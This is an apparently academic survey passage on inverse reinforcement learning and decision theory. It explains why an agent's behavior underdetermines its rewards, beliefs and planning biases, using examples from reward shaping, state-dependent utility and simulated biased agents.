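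Reward shaping, which adds rewards for intermediate steps, can make ends hard to distinguish from means. One chess program might get a reward only for winning. Another might also gain points for each piece it captures and lose points for each piece it gives up, with the net total subtracted when the game ends. Without discounting, the extra points always add up to zero, so the same moves are best for both programs. An observer could not tell from their games whether a program values a queen for its own sake or only as a means of winning.

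Cao and colleagues proved that for the maximal causal entropy model this freedom is complete. Take a policy π that gives every action some probability, and choose any function *v* for how good it is to be in each state. Exactly one reward function of state and action then fits both:

*R*(*s*, *a*) = α log π(*a* | *s*) + *v*(*s*) − γ Σ *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *v*(*s*′),

where the sum runs over the next states *s*′. Setting *v* to zero gives the familiar reward built from the logarithms of the action probabilities, which describes an agent that gains nothing by looking ahead. Any other *v* that varies between states describes an agent that acts partly for the sake of where it will end up. Cao and colleagues point out that many popular IRL methods in effect treat *v* as constant, so they tacitly assume a short-sighted agent.

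*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this kind of result from finite sets of states and actions to much more general ones, including continuous sets. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that economists have long known the same problem from studying people's choices over time. They often solve it by convention, for example by setting the reward of one reference action to zero in every state. In the two-state world, setting the reward for staying put to zero in both A and B would leave only one reward that fits. But the behavior provides no evidence for that assumption, and it would be false for an agent that enjoys being in B.

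### What a wrong discount factor does

The shaping rewards cancel only at the discount factor used to compute them. Suppose the agent in the two-state world gets a reward of 1 for every step that ends in A and 0 for every step that ends in B. At γ = 0.9, it should stay in A. Shaping with Φ(B) = 1000 adds 900 to the reward for moving to B and subtracts 100 from the reward for every later step there. These changes cancel at γ = 0.9, so the agent should still stay in A.

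For an agent with a discount factor of 0.89, the later costs in this shaped reward weigh slightly less. Moving to B and staying there is worth 900 − 809 = 91, while staying in A is worth about 9. The agent should therefore go to B and never return, although under the original reward it should stay in A at either discount factor.

An observer who gets the discount factor slightly wrong can therefore infer the wrong reward. Suppose the shaped reward is the agent's true reward and the agent discounts at 0.9, so it stays in A. An observer who assumes 0.89 will reject that reward, because an agent maximizing it at 0.89 would go to B. With a larger potential, an even smaller error would cause the same reversal.

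### Rewards that cancel across outcomes

Another ambiguity arises when chance determines which of several next states an action leads to. The agent's choice depends only on the average reward over those states, so lowering the reward for some and raising it for others doesn't affect the choice if the average stays the same. Skalse and Abate call any change that preserves this average for every state and action ***S*′-redistribution**.

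For example, an action might lead to X or Y with equal probability. A reward of 2 for X and 0 for Y averages 1, and so does a reward of 1,000 for X and −998 for Y, so an agent would behave the same under both. If the probability of X rises to 0.51, the first average becomes 1.02 and the second about 21. If it falls to 0.49, they become 0.98 and about −19. If an outcome never happens, the agent's behavior places no constraint on its reward until a change in the environment makes that outcome possible.

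Skalse and Abate describe a case in which two rewards become exact opposites when the environment changes. An agent moves on a slippery grid whose edges wrap around. When it tries to go right, it lands directly to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right, each with probability one third, and the other directions work similarly. One reward gives 1 for any move with a rightward part and −1 for any with a leftward part. Another could give −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each rightward diagonal, with the signs reversed for leftward moves. On the slippery grid, both rewards average 1 for trying to go right, −1 for trying to go left, and 0 for trying to go up or down. If the floor dries and every move goes straight, the first reward favors going right and the second favors going left.

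### Harmless in one environment but not in the next

Skalse and Abate proved that shaping and redistribution are the only ambiguities for the Boltzmann-rational and maximal causal entropy models. Neither affects the ranking of policies in the environment where the agent was acting. An observer who has the right model and the complete policy will therefore infer a reward that ranks all policies correctly in that environment, even if its values are very different from the true ones.

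*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) showed that perfect agents reveal less about their rewards than imperfect ones, because more rewards are consistent with optimal behavior. Rewards that share the same optimal policies can still rank all the other policies differently. If the agent always takes the same one of two equally good actions, the observer cannot tell that the other was equally good.

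The guarantee no longer holds when someone uses the inferred reward in a new environment. To measure the possible error, Skalse and Abate developed a distance between reward functions. It is 0 when two rewards rank all policies the same way and 1 when they rank them in opposite ways, and a small distance means that acting on the wrong reward loses little of the true reward. They proved that for every policy an observer could see, some two rewards that fit it are at distance 1 in the new environment. This holds for all three standard models and for any change in the transition probabilities, however small. It also holds for any change in the discount factor, as long as the agent's actions affect what happens next.

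People who infer goals often want to use them in a new environment. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a tax on financial transactions. Investors will trade differently once the tax exists, so predicting its effect requires knowing what they want, not just how they trade now. AI developers face a similar problem when they move a model from testing to public use.

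### When the assumed planner is slightly wrong

So far we have assumed that the observer has the right behavioral model, which is never quite true with people. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) worked out how the real agent can differ from each assumed model without spoiling the inferred reward. The table lists these differences.

| Assumed model | Inferred reward still has the right optimal policies | Inferred reward still ranks all policies correctly |
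|---|---|---|
| Optimality | no error allowed | no error allowed |
| Boltzmann rationality | any agent that tries every action sometimes and the best ones most often | only β may be wrong |
| Maximal causal entropy | no simple description known | only α may be wrong |

The Boltzmann-rational model is the most robust to wrong assumptions about an agent's mistakes. An observer who uses it can learn which policies are optimal without knowing exactly how the agent errs, as long as the agent chooses the best action more often than any other. The weak-willed student, who wants to study but plays every evening, doesn't meet this condition.

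Under each of the models, even a small error in the assumed discount factor or transition probabilities can lead the observer to infer a badly wrong reward. Skalse and Abate proved this in 2024, building on their result about new environments. In 2023, they had presumed that the inferred reward would still be roughly right. Suppose the agent discounts at 0.9 and the observer assumes 0.89. Some pairs of rewards produce identical behavior in the agent but rank policies in opposite ways at 0.89. The observer infers the same reward in either case, and it cannot be close to both. For at least one of the two, the error is at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, which they consider very large.

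Even with an accurate planner, the observer must estimate the policy from a limited record, and a small error in that estimate can also be serious. A Boltzmann-rational agent that takes one of two actions 50.5% of the time slightly prefers that action, but if it takes the action 49.5% of the time, it slightly prefers the other. An observer with a short record could easily confuse the two cases and infer the opposite reward. Skalse and Abate show that ignoring rewards with small numbers, on the grounds that such an agent is nearly indifferent, does not remove the problem, because shaping can add large numbers to a reward that barely affects behavior.

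These are worst-case results, and the rewards that produce the worst cases often look contrived, such as one that gives 900 points for entering a room and takes away 100 for every minute spent in it. An observer who considers such rewards unlikely could do much better than the theorems guarantee, and Skalse and Abate sketch how to include such judgments. They also cite experiments by Chan, Critch and Dragan in which wrong models of human behavior led to large errors in the inferred reward, but better models reduced those errors. So improving the model can help in practice, even though no finite amount of improvement comes with a guarantee.

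This sensitivity to the discount factor is still worrying, because reinforcement learning researchers often choose the factor somewhat arbitrarily, and it can be hard to work out afterwards which value produced a given policy. For people, the error may be larger than a wrong value of γ. All three models discount by the same proportion at every step, while much psychological research suggests that people discount steeply over short delays and more gently over long ones.

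### Watching the agent in several environments

If two rewards lead to the same behavior in one environment but different behavior in another, an observer can tell them apart by watching the agent in both.

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Amin and Singh distinguished two reasons why a reward may not be unique. Some rewards, such as a reward and its double, would produce the same behavior in any environment. They call this ambiguity representational and consider it superficial. They call the ambiguity experimental when the rewards would produce different behavior in some environment, but nobody has observed the agent there.

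An observer who can choose the environments can eliminate the experimental ambiguity quickly. The number of environments needed grows only with log(*d*/ε), where *d* is the size of the reward function and ε is the permitted error. For an observer with a limited choice of environments and only a few demonstrations, Amin and Singh also designed an algorithm that picks each new environment to shrink the set of possible rewards as much as it can. In a simple maze, it clearly outperformed methods that used a single environment. A follow-up, *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), used several tasks to learn rewards that carry over to new ones.

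An observer does not always need to design the environments. Cao and colleagues proved that two of them can be enough to fix the reward up to an added constant, if the pair is **value-distinguishing**. The condition concerns payments that shaping could explain in both environments at once. Formally, it considers two functions *v*₁ and *v*₂ of the state that satisfy

*v*₁(*s*) − γ₁ Σ *T*₁(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *v*₁(*s*′) = *v*₂(*s*) − γ₂ Σ *T*₂(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *v*₂(*s*′)

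for every state and action. The pair is value-distinguishing if this is possible only when at least one of the functions is constant. Any shaping that varies between states must then show up in one of the two environments.

The environments may differ only in the discount factor. In the two-state world, the added rewards of 0, 9, −1 and −10 had no effect on behavior at γ = 0.9. To have no effect at γ = 0.5 as well, they would have to come from a different potential. The 0 for staying in A requires Φ(A) = 0, and the −1 for staying in B requires Φ(B) = 2. But these values would add 1 for moving from A to B, and the added reward for that move is 9. So the added rewards must affect the behavior of an impatient agent. If the original reward is 1 for each step that ends in A, an agent with γ = 0.5 stays in A without the added rewards and moves to B with them.

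Rolland and colleagues put the condition in a form that a computer can check. They write a set of linear equations whose unknowns are the values of all states in both environments, so *n* states give 2*n* unknowns. The reward is unique up to a constant exactly when the matrix of these equations has rank 2*n* − 1, which leaves one degree of freedom. The method extends to three or more agents (called "experts" in the paper). It is less reliable when the observer has to estimate the transition probabilities from data, because tiny errors can change a matrix's rank. Rolland and colleagues therefore also derived a condition for approximate probabilities.

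They found one ambiguity that observing more experts cannot resolve. Many environments contain something that affects the agent but that the agent cannot affect, such as the weather. A shopkeeper may love or hate sunny days but cannot bring them about, so this part of the reward never influences a choice. Someone predicting how the shopkeeper will run the shop can ignore it, but an assistant that could control the weather would need to know it.

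A reward can also transfer without being unique. Rolland and colleagues give conditions under which any reward that fits two experts leads to optimal behavior in a third environment. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a result of this kind from 2022, which requires the environments' transition matrices to be linearly independent. The choice of environments matters more than the amount of data from each. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two small grids with the same features but different layouts. A learner taught in one grid recovers a reward that works in both, but a learner taught only in the other can fail in the first, even with unlimited feedback.

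All of these methods assume that the planner is known. The two-environment results also assume that the observer knows each agent's discount factor and that the agents have the same reward. In the two-state world, an observer who sees a patient agent stay in A and an impatient one move to B can infer the reward only by assuming that the difference is due to patience. Without that assumption, the second agent might prefer B, or might want to be in A and plan badly.

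## Beliefs as a third unknown

The impatient agent that moved to B might also be mistaken about the world. It might want to be in A, plan perfectly, and wrongly believe that it is in B, so it moves to try to reach A.

So far, the planner *p* has included both an agent's knowledge and its reasoning skill. Separating them leaves three unknowns: the reward, the quality of the planning, and the **world model**, which is the agent's picture of how its actions lead to outcomes. For example, the chess program that lost its queen may have been trying to win and planning well, but a bug may have left the bishop off its internal board. The methods for inferring rewards in the last section assume that the agent's world model is correct. Without that assumption, even a perfect planner's choices can fit more than one combination of reward and world model.

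### How beliefs and desires trade off

In standard decision theory, a rational agent picks the action *a* with the highest expected utility, Σ *P*(*s*)·*U*(*s*, *a*), summed over the possible states of the world *s*. The probability *P*(*s*) and the utility *U*(*s*, *a*) enter only as a product, so doubling one and halving the other leaves the expected utility unchanged.

A pessimist and a dandy are each deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The pessimist thinks the probability of rain is 0.5. The dandy thinks it is 0.25, but cares twice as much as the pessimist about what happens in the rain and two thirds as much about what happens in dry weather.

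| | *P*(rain) | Utility in rain: umbrella / none | Utility in dry weather: umbrella / none | Expected utility: umbrella / none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 0.5 | 8 / 0 | 3 / 9 | 5.5 / 4.5 |
| Dandy | 0.25 | 16 / 0 | 2 / 6 | 5.5 / 4.5 |

Both take the umbrella, and they would also agree on every other choice, including every bet on the weather. In general, an agent's choices stay the same if we multiply each state's probability by a positive number, which can differ between states, and divide all utilities in that state by the same number. If the new probabilities don't add up to 1, we can rescale them all by the same factor without changing the choices. A rational agent's choices are therefore compatible with any probabilities, as long as every state the agent takes into account has a probability above zero.

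Watching the two people learn does not tell them apart either. Suppose a falling barometer is four times as likely before rain as before dry weather. When they see one, the pessimist raises the probability of rain from 0.5 to 0.8 and the dandy raises it from 0.25 to 0.57. They still choose alike, because the evidence changes both sets of products in the same proportions. But if someone persuades both that the probability is 0.4, the pessimist leaves the umbrella at home (5.4 against 5.0) and the dandy takes it (7.6 against 3.6). The difference between their explanations therefore matters when someone plans to correct an agent's beliefs. If an AI system takes no precautions against some accident, for example, better information will help only if the system cares about the accident and underestimates its probability.

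### Whether bets reveal beliefs

Economists and statisticians have argued about this trade-off for decades under the name of **state-dependent utility**. In 1954 Leonard Savage proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms acts as if it were maximizing expected utility, with a single probability for each event. These probabilities are unique only if a given prize is worth the same in every state. Without that assumption, an observer can't work out people's beliefs from the bets they accept, although many readers took Savage's proof to mean that they could.

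Robert Aumann challenged Savage on this point in a letter, published as *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (1987). His example is a Mr. Smith, whose wife is about to have an operation that will either cure or kill her. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, makes Mr. Smith a surgeon whose wife wants his expert opinion, and works through four ways her death might change what money means to him.

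Suppose Mr. Smith thinks his wife's operation has an even chance of success, and suppose he would enjoy money half as much if she died. He values a dollar paid on success twice as highly as a dollar paid on failure, so an observer using Savage's method would conclude that he puts the probability of success at two thirds. If he would be too devastated by her death to care about money, the observer would conclude that he considers her death impossible. In both cases his preferences satisfy all of Savage's axioms, so the observer cannot detect the error from his bets.

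Other reactions can be detected from his choices. Suppose that if his wife died, money would keep its value but Mr. Smith would become more cautious, so that a prize of *x* dollars is worth *x* to him if she lives and √*x* if she dies. He must choose between a bet on her death, which he gives a probability of 0.5, and a bet on her survival combined with a lucky draw, which he gives a probability of 0.1. For a prize of $100 he prefers the less likely event, since 0.1 × 100 = 10 and 0.5 × 10 = 5. For a prize of $9 he prefers the bet on her death, since 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 and 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. Because the size of the prize changes which event he seems to think more likely, the observer can tell that something is wrong with the method.

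Savage replied that Aumann had described the prizes incompletely. Mr. Smith is choosing between outcomes such as "$50 and the operation has failed" and "$50 and the operation has succeeded", and each could have a fixed value. But Savage's method requires preferences over every assignment of prizes to states, so Mr. Smith would also have to evaluate impossible options, such as getting "$50 and the operation has succeeded" when it has failed. Baccelli also objects that the reply would rule out state-dependent utility by definition, although insurance economists routinely study examples of it, such as the way people often value money differently when they are ill.

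Karni (1996), in *Probabilities and Beliefs*, concluded that constant utility is a tacit convention that does not follow from Savage's axioms, so the resulting probabilities need not be the agent's beliefs. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, adapts an example from Schervish and colleagues that shows how arbitrary the convention can be. Two currencies will trade one for one if an event happens, but if it does not, a unit of the second will be worth two units of the first. An observer who assumes that the first currency has a constant value might infer that the agent gives the event a probability of 1/2, while an observer who assumes this of the second currency would infer 1/3 from the same choices by the same agent.

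Some decision theorists accept the ambiguity and work only with the products, which are enough to predict many kinds of behavior. This is reasonable for an economist forecasting demand for insurance, but it doesn't help Mrs. Smith, who needs to know what her husband believes.

### The version in Jeffrey's theory

Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which rests on a theorem by Ethan Bolker, avoids Savage's impossible options. The agent ranks propositions, such as "it rains and I have an umbrella", by how much it would welcome the news that they are true. The desirability *V*(*X*) of a proposition *X* is the average value of the ways *X* could be true, weighted by their probabilities. The theory doesn't need constant utility, because it allows the weather to affect the value of anything.

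Its probabilities are not unique, however. If we set the desirability of a proposition that is certain to be true at 0, then

*P*′(*X*) = *P*(*X*)(1 + *cV*(*X*)) and *V*′(*X*) = *V*(*X*) / (1 + *cV*(*X*))

rank all propositions in the same order as *P* and *V*, for any number *c* that keeps 1 + *cV*(*X*) positive. Suppose rain and dry weather each have a probability of 0.5, with desirabilities of −1 and 1. Setting *c* = 0.5 lowers the probability of rain to 0.25 and changes its desirability to −2, while dry weather gets a probability of 0.75 and a desirability of 2/3. These are the same factors that turned the pessimist into the dandy.

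Samet and Schmeidler (2019) describe Bolker's representation as a ratio of two measures, which helps explain this freedom. The desirability of *X* is *P*(*X*)*V*(*X*) divided by *P*(*X*), and adding a small multiple of the numerator to the denominator keeps the ratios in the same order.

The freedom is narrower than in the umbrella case, where each state could have its own factor. Here a single number *c* fixes all the changes, and two equally desirable propositions keep their relative probabilities. If desirabilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit, *c* must be 0 and the probabilities are unique.

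A dissertation, *The Representation of Beliefs and Desires Within Decision Theory* (1997), interprets the non-uniqueness as a formal statement of the general problem that observed behavior does not determine which beliefs and desires an agent has. It looks for a solution in what agents think of conditional information. Baccelli places Jeffrey in an introspective tradition that does not try to infer beliefs from choices. On that view, the non-uniqueness limits what an observer can learn from preferences but gives no reason to doubt that the agent has definite beliefs.

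### Evidence that could separate them

Karni and David Schmeidler proposed asking agents for preferences that don't depend on their own beliefs. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) generalizes their result. Mr. Smith would compare imaginary lotteries with stated probabilities, such as an even chance of "$50 and the operation has succeeded" or "$100 and the operation has failed". If his answers show that money is worth half as much to him after a failure, an observer can adjust for this when interpreting his bets and recover his belief that the operation has an even chance of success. The method requires his real and imaginary preferences to agree about prizes within each state.

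But he can never act on these imaginary preferences, because nobody can offer him a choice between a world where the operation has a 50% chance and one where it has an 80% chance. The observer has to rely on what he says and, as with the student's sigh, also assume that he is sincere.

Jacques Drèze suggested looking at agents who can influence events. An archer whom we pay to miss can miss on purpose, which at first seems to make it harder to infer the archer's beliefs. But an agent that acts under several different probabilities limits how an observer can rescale them. Suppose one bet leads the archer to hit the target with a probability of 1/2 and another with a probability of 3/4. Let *x* and *y* be the factors by which the observer multiplies the probabilities of a hit and a miss. The results must add up to 1 for both bets:

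*x*/2 + *y*/2 = 1 and 3*x*/4 + *y*/4 = 1.

Either of these equations alone has infinitely many solutions, but both hold only when *x* and *y* equal 1, so only the original probabilities fit.

Baccelli proved a version of this for any finite number of states. The proof requires at least as many independent sets of probabilities as there are states. It also assumes that influencing events takes no extra effort and that a state affects utility in the same way whatever the agent does. In *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility* (2019), Baccelli found that influence over events is not enough in general.

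The same proof covers some agents that have no influence but depart from expected utility. One example is a cautious agent that considers several probability estimates and judges each option by the least favorable one. It may use different probabilities for different options, which again restricts the rescaling. Under these assumptions, the agent whose beliefs can't be identified is the one that follows expected utility theory perfectly. In inverse reinforcement learning, the behavior of perfect planners also revealed the least about their rewards.

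### When the goal is known but the beliefs are not

An observer who knows the agent's utilities no longer faces this trade-off, but may still be unable to predict the agent's choices in a new situation. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, by Alexis Bellot, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind, works out how much such an observer can infer.

It represents both the world and the agent's beliefs about it as **structural causal models**. Such a model computes each variable from other variables and from hidden factors, which follow a probability distribution. No variable may influence itself, even indirectly. To represent an intervention, such as a drug that fixes blood pressure at a certain level, one replaces the rule that computes blood pressure with a constant and leaves the other rules unchanged.

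The agent chooses whatever maximizes expected utility according to its own model. It is **grounded** in an environment if, for every decision, its model gives the observable variables their true joint probabilities. A grounded agent knows how often each combination of outcomes follows each decision, but it can still be wrong about why, because different causal mechanisms can produce the same frequencies.

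In the paper's main example, a medical AI chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1. Patients fall into five hidden types, all equally common. Blood pressure is either 0 or 1, and an outcome of 1 means the treatment worked. Each pair of outcomes in the table lists the outcome of treatment 0 first.

| Patient type | Natural blood pressure | Outcomes in training | Pressure fixed at 1, model A | Pressure fixed at 1, model B |
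|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Success rate** | | **0.4, 0.6** | **0.2, 0.8** | **0.8, 0.4** |

Models A and B both match the training data perfectly, and under both, treatment 1 is better on average in training. Doctors then want to use the AI for patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at 1. An AI with model A still prefers treatment 1, because it expects a success rate of 0.8 with treatment 1 and 0.2 with treatment 0. An AI with model B switches to treatment 0, because it expects a success rate of 0.8 with treatment 0 and 0.4 with treatment 1. The AI's past behavior does not show which model it has.

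Suppose model A is correct but the AI uses model B. The AI will prescribe treatment 0, and only 20% of patients will recover instead of 80%. Someone reviewing the results might suspect that the AI had stopped caring about recovery, even though its goal is right and its planning is perfect.

### What behavior can still rule out

The models disagree only about patient types 2, 3 and 5, who make up 60% of patients. Nobody has seen these patients with a blood pressure of 1, so the data don't show how they would respond. Treatment 0 works for the 20% of patients in type 4, and might work for anywhere between none and all of that 60%, so its success rate is between 0.2 and 0.8. By the same reasoning, the success rate of treatment 1 is between 0.4 and 1. These ranges overlap, so either treatment could be better in the AI's model.

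Theorem 1 turns this comparison into a general test for interventions that fix certain variables. An observer can rule out a decision exactly when some alternative would still be better if, in the unseen cases, the alternative did as badly as the data allow and the decision did as well as they allow. An agent is **weakly predictable** if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and **strongly predictable** if only one decision remains.

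The test is easier to pass when the new situation was already common in training. Suppose that 90% of the training patients had a blood pressure of 1, and that among them treatment 1 always worked and treatment 0 worked half the time. Under the second drug, treatment 1 would then succeed at least 90% of the time and treatment 0 at most 55%, so the observer could be sure that the AI would choose treatment 1. This helps with safety because an observer may be able to rule out a dangerous decision without knowing exactly what the agent will do. Observing the agent in several environments in which it is grounded can further narrow the ranges of possible success rates.

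Vague information about a change can make an AI less predictable. If the AI learns only that something about blood pressure is different in a new hospital, an observer can't rule out any decision. Data about the new patients help somewhat. In one version of the example, the AI knows that 90% of the new patients have a blood pressure of 1, compared with 40% in training. For these patients, it can then expect treatment 0 to beat treatment 1 by at most about 0.55, but it could still expect treatment 1 to beat treatment 0 by as much as 1, a bound that rules nothing out.

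Behavior reveals even less about whether an agent regards its own decisions as fair. Under the paper's counterfactual definition, a decision is fair if the same person would have done equally well as a member of another group. Nobody can observe the same person in both groups. If people in one group have an average outcome of 0.6, the agent might believe that belonging to the other group would have changed it by anything from −0.6 to +0.4. This range always includes zero, so an observer can never show that the agent considers its decision unfair. The range also always has a width of 1, which is too wide to show that the agent considers the decision nearly fair.

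The paper's introduction lists harm alongside fairness as something that behavior cannot reveal, but its theorem on harm shows that behavior does narrow the AI's view of harm to a range. In the paper, a decision harms someone if that person would have done better under a default decision. Among patients with a natural blood pressure of 0, each treatment works for one third. The AI may believe that both treatments help the same third, so choosing treatment 1 over treatment 0 harms nobody. Or it may believe that they help different people, so the choice harms up to a third of these patients. This range may or may not be enough to reassure the AI's developers.

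These results assume that the agent knows its training environment accurately and always chooses the best action. These assumptions can be partly relaxed. If the agent's probabilities may differ slightly from the real ones, the largest possible advantage of treatment 0 in the original example grows from 0.4 to 0.55, and that of treatment 1 from 0.8 to 0.88. The theorems also assume unlimited data and no feedback loops, and they do not use anything the agent says about its plans.

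Knowing the goal is the hardest of these assumptions to justify for a trained AI. The observer must measure the utility that the agent is maximizing, but a medical AI trained to improve a biomarker might have adopted its own notion of health. If at least 90% of patients who are healthy by the biomarker are also healthy by the AI's notion, the paper still shows that treatment 0 can beat treatment 1 by at most 0.64, and treatment 1 can beat treatment 0 by at most 0.82. If nothing links the AI's notion of health to the biomarker, both limits rise to 1, and the AI's past behavior doesn't narrow the range of possible differences between the treatments.

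## Assumptions that restore an answer, tested on simulated agents

An observer cannot rule out any reward without assuming something about the agent's planner, but assuming one exact planner usually means choosing the wrong planner. Researchers have therefore tried weaker assumptions that narrow down the reward while leaving the planner partly open. They mostly test these on simulated agents, whose rewards and biases they set themselves, so they can check whether a method recovers them.

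### A list of known biases

One approach is to list the ways agents go wrong and infer from the data which of them apply. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, did this for false beliefs and for **hyperbolic discounting**, under which a reward *d* steps away counts for 1/(1 + *kd*) of its full value. The constant *k* sets how impatient the agent is. Such an agent can change its mind as a reward gets closer.

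The simulated agents walk through a small neighborhood looking for somewhere to eat. Suppose *k* is 1, a donut is worth 6, and a meal at the vegetarian cafe is worth 14. One donut store is 3 steps away. The cafe is 6 steps away in another direction, and the path to it passes a second donut store after 4 steps.

| Where the agent is | Value of the nearest donut | Value of the cafe | What the agent does |
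|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 6/4 = 1.5 | 14/7 = 2 | sets off for the cafe |
| At the second donut store | 6/1 = 6 | 14/3 = 4.7 | stops for a donut |

A perfect planner would not take this route, because if it had wanted a donut all along, it would have gone to the first store. Hyperbolic discounting explains the route and limits how strong the agent's preference for the cafe can be. If donuts are worth 6, the cafe must be worth more than 10.5 for the agent to set out for it, and less than 18 for the agent to stop at the second store. An agent that foresees its own weakness may take a longer path to the cafe to avoid the store.

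The method assigns a probability to every combination of preferences, beliefs, impatience, foresight and noise, and several often remain plausible. For example, an agent that takes the longer path to the cafe may be avoiding temptation, or it may have been heading for a noodle shop on that path without knowing that the shop was closed.

In one test, an agent ate donuts on two walks, and on a third it took the longer path and ate at the cafe. A method without hyperbolic discounting infers that this agent prefers donuts, but Evans and colleagues' method gave a 59% probability that it prefers the cafe. They compared this with the judgments of 50 people, of whom 54% chose the cafe. This is weak support because the margin of error was 7 percentage points, so the result is consistent with an even split. They also listed finding a better standard than human judgment as a priority.

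The approach fails when the true bias is missing from the list. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student has underestimated how long the work takes, as people often do. An observer whose list contains only hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing. An assistant that believed this might delete the paper so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

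Researchers keep adding to the list. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) estimates biases in what a person pays attention to, and tests its method on artificial agents in driving scenes from real roads. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) simulates people who attend to only some features of a task while showing a robot how to do it. Each addition covers more cases, but no one can confirm from the behavior that the list is complete.

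### Learning the planner from data

Shah and colleagues tried to do without a list by training a neural network to plan as the agent does. They assumed that an agent plans in the same way in similar environments, which rules out a planner that behaves arbitrarily in each new one. This assumption doesn't rule out the sign-flipped twin, because an agent can minimize −*R* in every environment. Observing many agents that share a planner doesn't rule it out either. Shah and colleagues therefore also assumed either that the agent is close to optimal or that the observer already knows its reward in some tasks.

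Shah and colleagues ran the tests on 14-by-14 grids where seven squares carried a reward or a penalty and moves sometimes slipped sideways. They simulated six kinds of agent: a perfect planner, two hyperbolic discounters (one that accounted for its own future temptation and one that did not), a short-sighted agent, and two that were too confident or too cautious about where their moves would lead. Each also had a noisy version, making twelve agents in all. Every method used 8,000 demonstrations, and the version with known rewards was given the reward for 7,000 of them. To build in near-optimality, they first trained the planner network on simulated perfect planners, then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit the agent's behavior. They scored each method by planning perfectly for the reward it inferred and measuring how much of the maximum true reward this plan earned.

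On average across the twelve agents, the method with known rewards scored 89.5% and the one that started near optimal scored 86.4%. The method that assumed a noisily rational agent scored 79.7%, and the one that assumed a perfect agent scored 67.0%.

The learning methods' advantage over assuming perfection came almost entirely from the noisy agents. For the six agents without noise, assuming perfection and both learning methods all averaged about 87%. Shah and colleagues suspect this is because a biased agent that eventually reaches the best square still shows where that square is. Known rewards helped most with the noisy hyperbolic discounters, raising the score to more than 98%, compared with about 76% for an observer who assumed noisy rationality.

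The neural network introduced error because it only approximates planning. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact planning algorithm, the score for the perfect agent rose from about 87% to 98.1%. They concluded that the accuracy lost by approximating planning outweighed the benefit of learning the biases, and that for the foreseeable future methods would have to combine learning from data with what people already know about human biases. However, the exact algorithm scored only 8.7% for the noisy version of the same agent.

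An appendix reports how often each method correctly predicted the agent's next action on grids with the same rewards but walls in new places. This may be the paper's most important result. The figures for the perfect agent follow.

| Planner | Share of maximum reward | Actions predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planning algorithm | 98.1% | 25.7% |
| Network that started near optimal | 88.5% | 63.6% |
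| Network without that start | 2.6% | 72.4% |

Accuracy is low partly because several actions are often equally good. The network without the near-optimal start predicted behavior best, but the reward it inferred was nearly worthless. Choosing between these methods by how well they predicted behavior would therefore have selected the worst reward.

Christiano had argued in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* that this kind of failure is fundamental. In the "easy" problem, the observer has a person's complete policy and unlimited computing power, and only has to find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano considered even this wide open. Machine learning usually favors models that predict more accurately, but a perfectly accurate model of a person also reproduces the person's mistakes. An AI meant to make better decisions than the person has to discard those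 mistakes, and it can only identify them with a model of error. Christiano therefore called the error model "the main affair".

A simple error model can be good enough in a narrow domain, such as driving. Christiano doubted that one would work for designing a city or running a company. He thought that describing how people depart from the rational pursuit of fixed goals was probably no easier than describing their behavior completely. Even in Shah and colleagues' grids, which are about as narrow as a domain can be, the error model made the difference between scores of 88.5% and 2.6%.

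Later work has largely solved the engineering problem. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) dropped the planner and trained a network to infer rewards directly from examples of behavior. The network came close to the highest possible score on Shah and colleagues' benchmark. It also worked on simulated robot-arm tasks with very poor demonstrations, to the extent that these contained information about the goal. In principle, the method could even use behavior that isn't an attempt at the task, such as a gesture toward the goal.

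This method depends heavily on the assumption that agents share a planner. It needs many examples with known rewards, and the agents it is later applied to must plan the same way as those in the examples. Shah and colleagues point out that people may not plan consistently even from one task to the next, since they use special rules of thumb in areas they know well. People also improve with practice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier methods for modeling people's errors all assume that a person's policy stays fixed over time.

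### Errors as the best use of limited thought

Some apparent errors may be sensible. A chess player with ten seconds left should not examine every reply, and will sometimes lose a queen as a result. **Resource rationality** is the idea that people do as well as they can given the time and effort that thinking takes. If this is right, an observer might be able to derive people's biases from their computational limits instead of listing each bias.

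In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann accepted that many biases might turn out to be the best use of limited computation in the environments where humans evolved. But working this out in practice seemed extremely difficult to them, and it would require the false assumption that people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's. Christiano similarly worried that the most likely principled answer to what the human brain optimizes is something like reproductive success, which nobody wants an assistant to work toward.

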